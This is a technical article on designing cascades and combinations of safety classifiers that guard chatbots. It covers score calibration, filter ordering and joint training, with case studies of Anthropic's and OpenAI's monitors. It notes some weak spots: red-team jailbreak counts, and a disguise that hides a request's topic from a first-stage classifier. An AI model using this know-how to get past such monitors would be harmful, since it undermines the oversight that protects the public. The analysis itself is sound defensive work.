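Adding the two filters' log likelihood ratios double-counts any evidence they share. Suppose A's and B's scores have a correlation of 0.5 among harmful items, and also among harmless ones. With the same 2-to-3 weights and both filters running on everything, the sum catches 74.4% of harms, slightly fewer than the 75.0% that B catches alone. With the best weights, now 1 to 4, it catches only 76.7%. If the correlation reaches two thirds, the best weight for A is zero. The gain from combining scores therefore depends heavily on how different the filters are.

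### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems at Anthropic that guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last system adds together the scores of two very different filters.

The "last-generation" system is the team's own version of the earlier design, with one filter for the prompt and another for the answer. The second system replaces both with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. This also combines evidence, since a slightly suspicious prompt and a slightly suspicious answer can both raise the same score. The team set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

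The third system is a two-stage cascade with separately chosen thresholds. Its second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, that flags 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. The first stage is a model about a third the size, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal test sets. It accounts for roughly 77% of the cascade's computation and escalates about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which alone decides those cases.

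For the fourth system, the team trained a linear probe on the activations of the guarded chatbot. They first tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. With each filter set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks. It did better than the smaller language model and almost as well as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

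Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's let through fewer attacks than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two language models, which takes about a third more computation. The likely reason is that the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two language models did, as measured by rank correlation. The team measured this only on attacks, however, and false positives depend on how similarly the filters rank harmless requests.

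The team chose each pair's weights on the same test set they used to report results, which favours the combinations. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the bias for that pair is probably small. More importantly, the team didn't test the same pair as a block-if-any chain or a cascade with jointly chosen thresholds, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from adding scores and how much comes from having a second, different filter.

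The production system uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the first stage and escalates an exchange to a Haiku classifier when the probe's score passes a threshold. The final score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Both z values are logits, or log odds of harm. The probe's larger weight doesn't mean it is the better filter, because a weight also depends on how widely a filter's logits spread.

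The following table gives the team's results. Compute is relative to the last-generation system, and a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
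| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The fall in computation is by far the largest effect. The production system escalated about 5.5% of traffic and used roughly an eighth of the cascade's computation. Anthropic estimates the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The production system refused more traffic than the two systems before it. Anthropic's announcement describes an 87% drop relative to the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original classifiers. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third. The production figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the filters scored real traffic without blocking it, while the others come from the first week after each system's launch.

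The vulnerability rates rest on few discoveries: 13 in 695,000 queries for the last generation, 2 in 226,000 for the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 for the cascade and 1 in 198,000 for the production system. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce one vulnerability or none almost half the time. Even at the last generation's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The production system may well be the most robust of the four, but these counts are weak evidence for it. Its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme found none for the cascade either, although experts outside the programme did.

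Too much changed between systems to credit any one design choice. The four systems guarded three different chatbots, and the filters moved from Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5. The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but its updated second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline account for a factor of three. The thresholds changed too, and the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. No test compared separately and jointly tuned thresholds on the same filters.

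Two refusal rates are weak evidence that tuning the stages separately did the cascade little harm. If the filters were independent, a first stage that escalates 10% of traffic would clear about 90% of the second stage's false positives and leave most of the allowance unused. But the cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, close to the exchange classifier's 0.038%. If Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 behave similarly on this traffic, the first stage cleared almost nothing that the second would have flagged. That is plausible for two language models with the same kind of training, and it would mean there was little unused allowance to recover by setting the thresholds jointly.

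### Putting scores on the same scale

In the example with A and B, the best weights follow from known distributions. Real filters produce scores on different scales. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019), a study of recognising people from the area around their eyes, explains that each comparison program has its own range of scores, while a log likelihood ratio means the same thing whichever program produced it. Calibration turns a score into a log likelihood ratio.

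Scores can combine poorly even after they are rescaled to the same range. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) combines three risk signals that build up over a conversation, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With preset weights, the combined score ranked a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one 52.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. Weights chosen on validation data raised this to 78.4%, but they put 95% of the weight on one signal and none on another.

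A language model that serves as a filter usually writes "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) obtains a score from the model's logits for the two words. The logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe" is the log odds of harm. The developer can turn this into a log likelihood ratio by subtracting the log odds of harm in the filter's training data. A 90% probability of harm corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9 if half the training items were harmful, and 81 if only a tenth were.

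These outputs are often overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine such filters on twelve datasets and found that several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Even the best-calibrated filter for prompts had an average gap of 14 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

Overconfidence needn't matter when a filter is used alone. Multiplying all its log odds by three leaves the items in the same order, so the ROC curve stays the same and the developer can move the threshold to compensate. But when the log odds of several filters are added, that factor also multiplies the filter's weight in the sum. If A's log odds were three times too large, the weights of A and B would be 2 to 1 instead of 2 to 3, and recall would fall from 90.0% to 78.9%, which is lower than the best ordinary cascade achieves.

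Scores are usually calibrated by logistic regression on labelled items, which fits a straight line, α + βs, that converts a score s into log odds. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) explains the method for speaker recognition, where a program decides whether two recordings have the same speaker. Once the scores are calibrated, the chain should flag an item when its log likelihood ratio reaches log λ, where λ is the same weight on false positives as before. The base rate and the harm from each kind of error therefore determine the threshold.

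The constant α needs a correction if the calibration data contain unequal numbers of harmful and harmless items. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) notes that the fitted line gives a log likelihood ratio only when the class priors are equal. If 5% of the items are harmful and the developer hasn't reweighted them, the line is 2.9 too low. A developer who sets the final threshold by counting false positives can ignore this, because adding a constant to every score just moves the threshold by the same amount.

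Calibration can itself be separate or joint. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022) calibrates each recognition system by itself and adds the results, which is the right sum if the systems are conditionally independent. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) instead fits all the weights together:

log L ≈ α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂.

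The joint fit needs both filters' scores on the same labelled items, but it can give a filter less weight when that filter's evidence repeats the other's. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, separate calibration gives the 2-to-3 weights and 74.4% recall, while a joint fit with enough data gives the 1-to-4 weights and 76.7% recall.

A straight line is exactly right for A and B only because harmful and harmless scores have the same spread. If the spreads differ, the true log likelihood ratio of normally distributed scores is a curve. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) describes a method that can follow such a curve by fitting one distribution to each kind of item and taking the ratio of their heights at the observed score. As with thresholds set from a fitted curve, the results are least reliable at extreme scores.

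Brümmer and de Villiers recommend enough calibration data to produce at least 30 misses and 30 false positives at the intended threshold, so lower error rates require more data. A chain with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate needs about 300 harmful items and 30,000 harmless ones. Speaker recognition researchers learned this in 2010, when a standard evaluation began penalizing false positives far more heavily and many teams at first didn't know how to calibrate for it.

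Calibration on one kind of traffic may not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues corrected each filter's overconfidence by dividing its logits by a constant fitted on a single dataset. For the best-calibrated prompt filter, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy only from 14.4 to 14.0 points. The same filter had a high F1 score of 92.8% on prompts from jailbreak attacks, but its gap on them was 34.9 points.

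Another approach is to build a filter whose score is already an estimate of the log likelihood ratio. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that hides some of the words in a text and has a language model predict them twice, once with the label "safe" and once with "unsafe". The score measures how much better the predictions are with "unsafe". The filter's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.8 points, against 13.8 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional filter. But Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. Good ranking matters more in a filter whose score will be added to others, because a developer with enough labelled data can correct calibration afterwards, but rescaling can't improve ranking.

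### When a filter gives only a verdict

Some filters output only a verdict. Liu and colleagues note that closed models often don't provide logits, and a set of fixed rules may have no score. A verdict can still be added to the total by using its likelihood ratio. If the filter has recall r and false positive rate f, a flag adds log(r/f) and a clearance adds log((1 − r)/(1 − f)), which is negative for any useful filter. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that propose security requirements, and counts a model's failure to propose a requirement as evidence against that requirement.

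Suppose B is a commercial filter that flags 1% of harmless items and returns only yes or no. A flag from B adds 4.3 to the combined score, and a clearance subtracts 1.4. Under the 1% ceiling, the best rule then blocks items B flagged unless A scores them below −0.21, and items B cleared only if A scores them above 2.64. This catches 80.5% of harms, compared with 75.0% for B alone and 90.0% when both filters pass on their scores.

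A filter can also send a little extra information with its verdict. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* considers four identical sensors with normally distributed readings, each with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Flagging anything that at least two sensors flag gives 99.95% recall and a 1.4% false positive rate. When each sensor also sends one bit marking whether its reading was close to the threshold, the paper reports 99.98% recall and a 0.13% false positive rate, almost as good as combining the raw readings.

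That result looks too good. Recalculating it from the paper's distributions gives a false positive rate of about 0.5% at 99.95% recall, while passing on the full scores would give 0.05%. The extra bit still removes about two thirds of the false positives, but the full scores remove more than 95%.

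## Choosing the order of the filters

If the thresholds stay fixed, swapping two filters changes how much computation a chain uses but not its errors. In the best cascade of filters A and B under the 1% ceiling, A escalates about 35% of harmless items. If A uses 1 unit of computation per item and B uses 10, this cascade uses about 4.5 units per item with A first and slightly more than 10 with B first.

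### When order affects accuracy

A filter that runs second can use one threshold after a flag and another after a clearance. Rhim and Goyal prove that this has no advantage over using a single threshold in a block-if-any chain or an escalation cascade if the filters are conditionally independent. The order of the filters then changes neither the best thresholds nor the lowest expected loss from errors.

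In a block-if-any chain, the second filter's verdict matters only if the first filter cleared the item. A separate threshold for use after a flag would never change the outcome, so each filter has only one threshold that matters. Swapping the two filters leaves the formula for the expected loss from errors unchanged, so the thresholds that minimise it in one order also minimise it in the other. With more filters, the products in the formula get longer but stay symmetric. The same argument applies to a cascade, with flags and clearances exchanged. Overlap between the filters makes the best thresholds harder to find, but they still don't depend on the order, because the chain blocks the same items either way.

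Order can matter under other voting rules. If three filters vote and the majority decides, the second filter's verdict counts whether the first one flagged the item or cleared it, so the second filter can use a different threshold in each case. Rhim and Goyal computed the results for three voters with normally distributed noise of different strengths. The team did best when the voter of middling quality went first. The order of the other two made no difference, because after the first vote a majority requires a flag from either one of them or from both. With four voters and two flags needed, the second-best voter should go first. These patterns come from numerical examples, and Rhim and Goyal don't know whether they hold for other distributions or larger teams.

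If all the voters are equally good, knowing the earlier votes doesn't help under any such rule. An earlier flag makes harm more likely, which is a reason to lower the next threshold. But it also means that fewer further flags will block the item, which is a reason to raise it. The two effects cancel exactly. (The proof for more than two voters assumes that the first voter's threshold stays the same, which Rhim and Goyal checked numerically for up to nine.)

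Order also matters when the last filter can overrule the others. In the tandem version of the A-and-B example, B runs on everything, with a threshold that depends on A's verdict, and the pair catches 86.1% of harms. If B runs first and A makes the final decision, the best thresholds catch only about 83%. The last filter uses its own full score but only a single bit from the other filter, so it's better to put B last.

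The effect is larger in a cascade that adds the scores at the end. If A runs first and clears 90% of harmless items, and the weighted sum decides the rest, the cascade catches 74.2% of harmful items. Running B first at the same clearance rate raises this to about 89%, because B wrongly clears far fewer harmful items before the scores are combined. This gain requires running the better filter on every item, which a cascade is usually meant to avoid.

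### The cheapest order for independent filters

For plain chains, then, the developer can choose the order by cost alone. Let C₁ and C₂ be the filters' costs per item, and let s₁ and s₂ be the share of items for which each filter ends the process. In a cascade, a filter ends the process by clearing an item, and in a block-if-any chain by flagging it. If these events are independent, running filter 1 first is cheaper when

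C₁ + (1 − s₁)C₂ < C₂ + (1 − s₂)C₁.

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

C₁/s₁ < C₂/s₂.

The filter with the lower ratio of cost to probability of ending the process should therefore run first. The rule also works for longer chains, because swapping two neighbouring filters doesn't change which items reach the filters before or after them. The developer can therefore lower the cost of any order that breaks the rule by swapping two neighbours that are out of order.

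*Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy* (Young, Li and colleagues, 2015) uses this rule to order sensors that check cargo containers. It also accounts for delay by replacing each sensor's cost with a weighted sum of its cost and the time it takes. Strictly, the rule requires the filters' verdicts to be independent over all traffic, and they aren't independent if the filters share a tendency to flag harmful items. When harmful items are rare, the resulting error is negligible because almost all the computation goes to harmless ones.

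Suppose a filter that uses 1 unit of computation per item escalates 10% of traffic to a filter that uses 3. The cascade uses 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per item on average. In the reverse order it uses at least 3, because the heavier filter runs on every item. With the lighter filter first, that filter accounts for 77% of the computation, the same share as the first filter in Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

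The best order depends on how much compute each filter uses and how much traffic it clears. Suppose one filter uses 1 unit of compute per request and clears 20% of traffic, while another uses 3 units and clears 90%. Starting with the 1-unit filter takes an average of 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 units per request, while starting with the 3-unit filter takes 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1. The 1-unit filter should go first only if it clears more than 30% of traffic.

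A developer can use a similar calculation to decide whether to put another filter in front of a cascade. An extra filter saves computation if it uses less per item than the share of items it clears multiplied by the average computation per item in the rest of the chain. Adding a filter that uses 0.01 units and clears half of all traffic would reduce the average for the 1.3-unit cascade to 0.66 units. But an extra filter can only lower recall, so the developer also has to check how many harmful items it clears.

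In a block-if-any chain, order makes almost no difference. If two filters use 1 and 3 units of compute per item and each flags 1% of traffic, the chain averages 3.97 units with the smaller filter first and 3.99 with the larger one first, a difference of half a percent. About 98% of items pass both filters and use the full 4 units in either order. Reordering can't save a larger fraction of compute than the fraction of traffic the chain blocks, which is tiny for a usable chatbot.

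### Filters that clear the same items

The cost rule can give the wrong order when filters overlap. Suppose a cascade has three filters that each cost 1 unit per item. Running alone on 100 items, two small classifiers would clear 60 and 55, and a topic filter would clear 30, so the cost rule puts the topic filter last. But the first classifier also clears 53 of the second classifier's 55 items, while neither classifier clears any of the topic filter's 30. After the first classifier runs, 40 items remain. The second classifier would clear 2 of them, and the topic filter would clear 30. Running the topic filter second lowers the average cost from 1.78 units per item to 1.5.

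The greedy method accounts for this. The developer picks the filter with the lowest cost per item cleared, removes the items it clears, and remeasures the other filters on what remains. The developer repeats this until every filter has a place.

Greedy ordering isn't always best. Suppose one filter clears 50 items in 100, and two others clear 48 each, with no items in common. Each of those two also clears 25 of the items that the first filter clears. If all three use the same compute per item, the greedy method starts with the filter that clears 50, and the chain runs an average of 1.77 filters per item. Starting with the other two lowers the average to 1.56.

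The same problem arises in database systems when a query applies several filters to a stream of records. Database researchers call it pipelined filter ordering, or pipelined set cover, and have shown that the greedy order never takes more than four times as much compute as the best order. To see why, suppose N items remain and the greedy method picks a filter that uses C units of compute per item and clears n of them. No other filter clears more of these items per unit of compute, so any order that has used only NC/(2n) units per item can have cleared at most half of the N items. The greedy method uses NC units at this step, or NC/n for each item it clears. That is at most twice what the best order uses on each of at least half of the same items, and the two factors of two multiply to four.

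The guarantee matters mainly for databases with many filters. A safety chain with five filters has only 120 possible orders, and a developer who has saved every filter's scores on the same sample of traffic can calculate how much computation each order would use. The sample should look like real traffic, because a test set with many attacks would exaggerate how often items reach the later filters.

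Thresholds make the order harder to choose because they determine how many items each filter clears, so changing them can change which order is cheapest. In the earlier example, the filter that costs 1 should go second if its threshold lets it clear 20% of traffic, but first if a higher threshold lets it clear 40%. When filters overlap, moving one threshold also changes how many of the remaining items each later filter clears.

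The order also determines which thresholds fit within the budget. Suppose again that A takes 1 unit per item and B takes 10, and that the budget averages 2 units per item. With A first, the chain can escalate 10% of traffic to B and catch 73.1% of harms. With B first, the budget covers fewer than a fifth of items, so the chain catches less than 20% of harms. A developer with a tight budget should therefore compare complete designs, each with its own order and thresholds.

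Sometimes the developer can design the tests and their order separately. In *Optimal Index Policies for Anomaly Localization in Resource-Constrained Cyber Systems*, Cohen, Zhao and Swami (2014) consider a network where any component may be under attack. An attacked component does damage until it is tested, and only one test can run at a time. They prove that it is best to make each test as short as its error limits allow, then rank the tests by the chance of an attack times the damage per hour, divided by the test's expected length, and run the highest-ranked first. This works because every component gets tested regardless of the other tests' results. A safety team could use the same rule to decide which flagged accounts to review first, but not to order the filters in a cascade, where one filter's result determines whether the next one runs.

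### Evidence from cargo inspection

Research on cargo inspection gives the clearest figures on how much the filters' order and thresholds each matter. Ports use sensors to check containers for nuclear material or other contraband, and workers unpack any that look suspicious.

*Large Scale LP Model for Finding Optimal Container Inspection Strategies* (Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues, 2006) studies an imaginary port with four sensors. Sensor 1 costs $0.32 per container and works well, but detects only half of the dangerous ones. Sensor 2 costs $0.92 and is weak. Sensors 3 and 4 cost $57 and $176 and are more reliable. Unpacking a container costs $600, and the inspection has to find 81.5% of dangerous containers.

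They report an earlier search by two of the team, Stroud and Saeger, who found the best thresholds for each of more than 11,000 decision trees. A tree specifies which sensor to use next after each sensor's result. Most of the best trees follow the same logic for when to unpack a container, and 148 trees implement that logic with the sensors in different orders. The best seven of these cost $13.56 per container. They run sensors 1 and 2 on every container, sensor 3 on 14% and sensor 4 on 2%. The worst fourteen start with sensor 3 or 4 and cost more than $148 per container.

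Boros and colleagues then fixed each sensor's threshold separately, at the reading where the curves for safe and dangerous containers cross, and searched for the best trees with those thresholds. They also tried giving each sensor up to seven thresholds, so the next step could depend on roughly how high the reading was.

| Design, with 81.5% of dangerous containers found | Cost per container |
|---|---|
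| Thresholds tuned for each tree, worst orders of the best logic | More than $148 |
| Thresholds set sensor by sensor, best trees | $16.75 |
| Thresholds tuned for each tree, best order | $13.56 |
| Up to seven thresholds per sensor, best trees | $12.07 |

A bad order therefore costs more than ten times as much as a good one, but no sensible designer would start with a $176 scan. Setting thresholds separately adds about 24% to the cost, and finer readings save another 11%. Seven different trees tie for best, and many quite different ones come close. A designer can probably get most of the benefit of a good order without a search by putting the cheap sensors first, but the saving from joint thresholds is harder to find by common sense. All these figures come from a simulation with independent sensors and normally distributed readings, so they show what is possible and were not measured at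 a real port.

Searching over orders and thresholds together can take a lot of computation. With seven ranges of readings per sensor, there are more than 10⁵⁰ possible trees. Boros and colleagues avoided listing them by assigning a variable to each path a container could take through the sensors. This turned the search into a linear program with about 133,000 variables, which a desktop computer set up and solved in about 40 minutes. Madigan, Mittal and Roberts (2011) later developed faster algorithms for finding the best trees and thresholds.

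In *Port-of-Entry Inspection*, Elsayed, Young and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing the logic in advance. The cost rule then gives the best order for any set of thresholds, so they only have to search over the thresholds. In their examples, the share of dangerous containers could change the best order for a cascade but had little effect on the best order for a block-if-any chain.

Young and colleagues searched this way for designs that balance cost against delay. The total has a kink wherever the best order changes, and a standard optimisation method gave different answers from different starting thresholds. Trying every combination worked, but with three sensors the time rose from six minutes with thresholds 0.05 apart to more than 200 hours with thresholds 0.01 apart. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best designs found so far, took about ten and a half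 hours and didn't depend on the starting point.

We can learn little from their example about the value of a longer chain, though. In all three solutions they list, the first sensor has such a high threshold that fewer than one in 10,000 safe containers would reach another sensor. The other two sensors have thresholds so low that they flag around half of what they receive. The best chain is in effect a single sensor because they assume that a sensor takes about ten times as long at a threshold near zero as at the higher one.

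### A topic check before a harm check

OpenAI runs a two-tier monitor for biological risks on all traffic in ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use other software. A fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a slower reasoning model judges it.

The topic classifier would be useless as a blocking filter because it would block harmless biology requests along with harmful ones. OpenAI's biology categories include general scientific explanations, which OpenAI considers low-risk, as well as high-risk laboratory help and assistance with weapons. If 3% of requests are about biology and one request in 10,000 is harmful, at most one in 300 of the requests the classifier escalates is harmful. As the first stage of a cascade, though, it only has to clear many requests using little compute. If it uses 1 unit of compute per request and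 the reasoning model uses 100, the pair uses about 4 units per request on average, because only 3% of requests reach the reasoning model.

If the classifier labels 95% of harmful requests as biology and the reasoning model flags 90% of those, the monitor catches 85.5%. Loosening the topic check until it escalates 6% of traffic would increase compute use from 4 units to 7. If that raised the classifier's recall to 99%, the monitor would catch 89.1%.

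The requests the topic classifier misses may matter more than these averages suggest. In OpenAI's threat model, someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to keep probing the chatbot for weeks or months. If each harmful request had an independent 14.5% chance of getting past the monitor, someone who sent twenty would almost certainly be caught. But a disguise that hides the subject from the topic classifier could work every time, and the reasoning model would then receive none of the requests.

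OpenAI later activated the same kind of safeguards for GPT-5. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's protections as similar to those of its predecessors, with stronger measures against cyberattacks added.

### A word list before a classifier

Developers can also use a cascade to filter the text that a language model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from a training set of more than 400 million web pages, and from a smaller collection for the final stage of training. Their first filter counts how many of 6,178 technical terms a document contains. Documents with two or more go to ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier.

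The word list escalated 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the smaller collection. Running the classifier on these documents took about 0.25% of the computation needed to train the model. If the escalated documents are of average length, running it on everything would have taken almost 3%. The whole filtering process, including preparing the classifier's training data, took 0.83%.

Those percentages are based on arithmetic operations, and measuring machine time gives a different result. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors for a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, which is almost a fifth of the roughly 15,600 used to train one model. Some of the graphics processors may have been idle during the word search, which runs on ordinary CPUs. A developer who applies the ordering rule should measure whichever resource is in short supply, since a different unit could give a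 different order.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the word list has a recall of 98.0% on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and 98.2% when the test also includes web pages. They took those pages from documents that the word list had already escalated, so it couldn't miss any of them, and the second figure doesn't show that it works on web pages. Adding about a thousand harmful documents with no misses accounts for the small rise. Nobody labelled a sample of the web pages that the word list cleared, so its recall on ordinary web text is unknown.

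The team deliberately did little tuning and set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105. This removed about 5% of the smaller collection, or roughly half of what the word list had escalated from it. A threshold this low suits the last filter in a cascade if missing a dangerous document is much worse than losing a harmless one.

They also trained models with and without the classifier. A model trained on unfiltered text averaged 39.7% on questions about biological threats and 56.1% on tests of general knowledge. Filtering with the word list alone gave scores of 29.9% and 55.5%, and adding the classifier throughout gave 30.5% and 57.4%. Since filtering shouldn't improve general knowledge, differences of a point or two may be chance. The word list accounted for most of the drop in scores on biological threats, and any benefit from adding the classifier is too small to see clearly in these results.

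The classifier's training is also a reason to run the word list first. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier partly on web pages that the word list had escalated. If the classifier ran first, most of the pages it received would contain none of the technical terms, unlike those training examples.

### Limits on the choice of order

A developer can't always use the order that takes the least computation. An output filter needs an answer to check, so it can't run before the chatbot. An input filter can run later, but if it blocks a request after the chatbot has answered, the computation for the answer is wasted. The computation a filter needs can also depend on its position. For example, placing a probe before the chatbot would mean running part of the chatbot just to supply the probe with activations.

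Running the filters at the same time is sometimes better than running them in sequence, because it reduces delay. Suppose two filters take 50 and 200 milliseconds. In a block-if-any chain, almost every request goes through both, so running them together cuts the wait from 250 milliseconds to 200 and uses little extra computation. In a cascade that starts with the faster filter and escalates 10% of requests, the average wait is 70 milliseconds, but the escalated requests wait 250. Running both filters on every request would shorten that wait to 200 milliseconds but would lose the saving that justified the cascade.

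Some steps in a chain change the text. A program that decodes hidden messages should run before the filters that detect harmful content, while one that removes names and addresses might delete evidence that a later filter would use. The filters' outputs then depend on their position, so Rhim and Goyal's theorem doesn't apply and the developer has to test the accuracy of each order.

Privacy rules can also determine the order. A hospital might have to check conversations on its own computers before sending any to an outside company, even if the company's filter clears more items for the same money. If the local filter escalates 5% of conversations, the company receives only those, whereas it would receive all of them if its filter ran first.

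## Training the filters together

Training the filters together changes the scores they produce, which adjusting their thresholds or order does not. A developer can, for example, train a small first filter to clear requests that the second would wrongly block. Most of the evidence on whether joint training is worth the effort comes from face detection, medical imaging and web search, where the target is a face, a tumour or a relevant page rather than a harmful request.

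### One stage at a time

The best-known cascade is the face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones introduced in 2001 and described at length in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004). A photograph contains many small windows in which a face could appear, and almost all of them have no face. Each stage either rejects a window or passes it to the next stage, and only a window that passes every stage counts as a face. This escalation cascade is fast because it rejects most windows after a few simple measurements.

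The designer sets a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate for each stage. A training program builds each stage from simple classifiers, each based on one feature of the image, adding more until the stage meets both targets. It then freezes that stage and trains the next one on the windows that got through.

The whole detector's recall and false positive rate are the products of the stages' individual targets. Ten stages that each have 99% recall and a 30% false positive rate give an overall recall of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and an overall false positive rate of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. This holds even if the stages make overlapping mistakes, because each stage has to meet its targets on the windows it receives.

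But equal targets aren't necessarily the best. In the cascade of filters A and B, giving both filters the same false positive rate lowered recall by almost nine points compared with the best split. In a face detector, later stages have harder jobs because the only non-face windows they receive are those that got past every earlier stage. *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (Pang, Cao and Li, 2015) proves under simple assumptions that each new stage needs more classifiers than the one before. A fixed target of 30% therefore takes far more computation at the last stage than at the first.

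In *Joint Cascade Optimization Using a Product of Boosted Classifiers* (2010), Lefakis and Fleuret point out that a window just below the threshold at one stage is lost even if every other stage would have given it a high score. Each stage also learns as if it were the only one, and the later stages run short of training examples. If every stage passes 30% of empty windows, the program has to search about 500 million of them to find 10,000 to train the tenth stage on.

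### Replacing verdicts with probabilities

Joint training needs a way to tell how a small change in one filter affects the whole chain. Yes-or-no verdicts are no help, because a small change in a score usually leaves the verdict as it was. Raykar, Krishnapuram and Yu (2010), in *Designing Efficient Cascaded Classifiers*, therefore pretend during training that each filter flags an item at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with its score s:

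p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−s₁)), p₂ = 1/(1 + e^(−s₂)).

They call this a soft cascade. It flags an item with probability p = p₁p₂. The program calculates this product for each training item from that item's own scores, so it doesn't assume that the filters' mistakes are independent. If both filters give high scores to the same harmless requests, p is high for those requests and the loss goes up.

The whole chain then has a single loss:

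J = −Σ log p (over harmful items) − Σ log(1 − p) (over harmless items) + βT.

T is the average computation per item. With two filters that use C₁ and C₂ units, it is C₁ plus C₂ times the average of p₁. The developer raises β to save more computation. (Raykar and colleagues also add a penalty that makes the filters use fewer features.)

Training consists of nudging both filters' scores in whichever direction lowers J. Leaving computation aside, the upward nudge that a harmful item gives to the first filter's score is proportional to 1 − p₁, exactly as if that filter were learning alone. On a harmless item the two kinds of training differ. Alone, the filter would get a downward nudge of p₁. In the chain it gets

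(1 − p₁) · p/(1 − p).

Suppose the first filter has an even chance of flagging a harmless request (p₁ = 0.5), and the second would almost certainly clear it (p₂ = 0.02). The nudge is then about 0.005, compared with 0.5 in separate training. If the second filter would probably flag the request (p₂ = 0.9), the nudge is 0.41, nearly as large as in separate training. The first filter's limited capacity therefore goes towards harmless requests that no later filter will clear. The computation term adds another nudge towards clearing, which is largest for items with p₁ near 0.5.

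In a block-if-any chain, every filter has to clear a harmless request for it to get through, but only one has to catch an attack. Joint training would therefore push the filters to specialise in different attacks, because catching an attack that another filter already catches adds little.

Dundar and Bi (2007), in *Joint Optimization of Cascaded Classifiers for Computer Aided Detection*, trained their filters with a hinge loss, which is zero once a filter is right by a comfortable margin. For a harmless item, their method multiplies the filters' losses, so the item stops affecting training as soon as one filter clears it by that margin. For a harmful item, it uses the largest of the losses. If one filter badly misses an attack, improving the others on that attack doesn't lower the loss, so training stops adjusting them for it. With the loss that Raykar and colleagues use, training would keep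 adjusting all the filters to flag the attack.

Giving up on an attack that one filter misses makes sense for a fixed chain, because in a cascade that attack gets through whatever the other filters do. It makes less sense if someone might later replace that filter.

Dundar and Bi's program refits one filter at a time, keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until the loss stops falling. As with thresholds, it can get stuck at a local optimum. A cascade of neural networks doesn't need these rounds. Qin, Yan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Joint Training of Cascaded CNN for Face Detection* that backpropagation, the standard method for training a neural network, can update all the networks together.

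Training with soft verdicts creates a mismatch, because the finished chain gives hard ones. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.6, the soft cascade flags the item 36% of the time, while two filters with thresholds at 0.5 always flag it. *Learning Shallow Detection Cascades for Wearable Sensor-Based Mobile Health Applications* (2016) describes this mismatch as the main disadvantage of the soft cascade. Lefakis and Fleuret avoid most of it by keeping the probabilities in the finished detector and applying one threshold to their product. The detector can still stop early, because multiplying by another probability can never raise the product. If the threshold is 0.3 and the first filter gives 0.25, the product will stay below the threshold whatever the later filters give.

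Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Classifier Cascade for Minimizing Feature Evaluation Cost*, instead make the curve that converts scores to passing probabilities so steep that each stage almost makes a hard pass-or-fail decision. An item that scores 0.1 above a stage's threshold has a 99.3% probability of passing.

### How much joint training gained

To isolate the benefit of joint training, an experiment should compare filters trained jointly with the same kind of filters trained one after another, and tune the thresholds equally carefully for both. Only one of the studies in the table comes close to doing this.

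| Study | Task | Compared with | Result of joint training | Thresholds in the comparison chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundar and Bi | Polyps in bowel scans | Cascade built by AdaBoost, a different learning method | 31% less computation, and more accurate | Tuned to a recall target at each stage |
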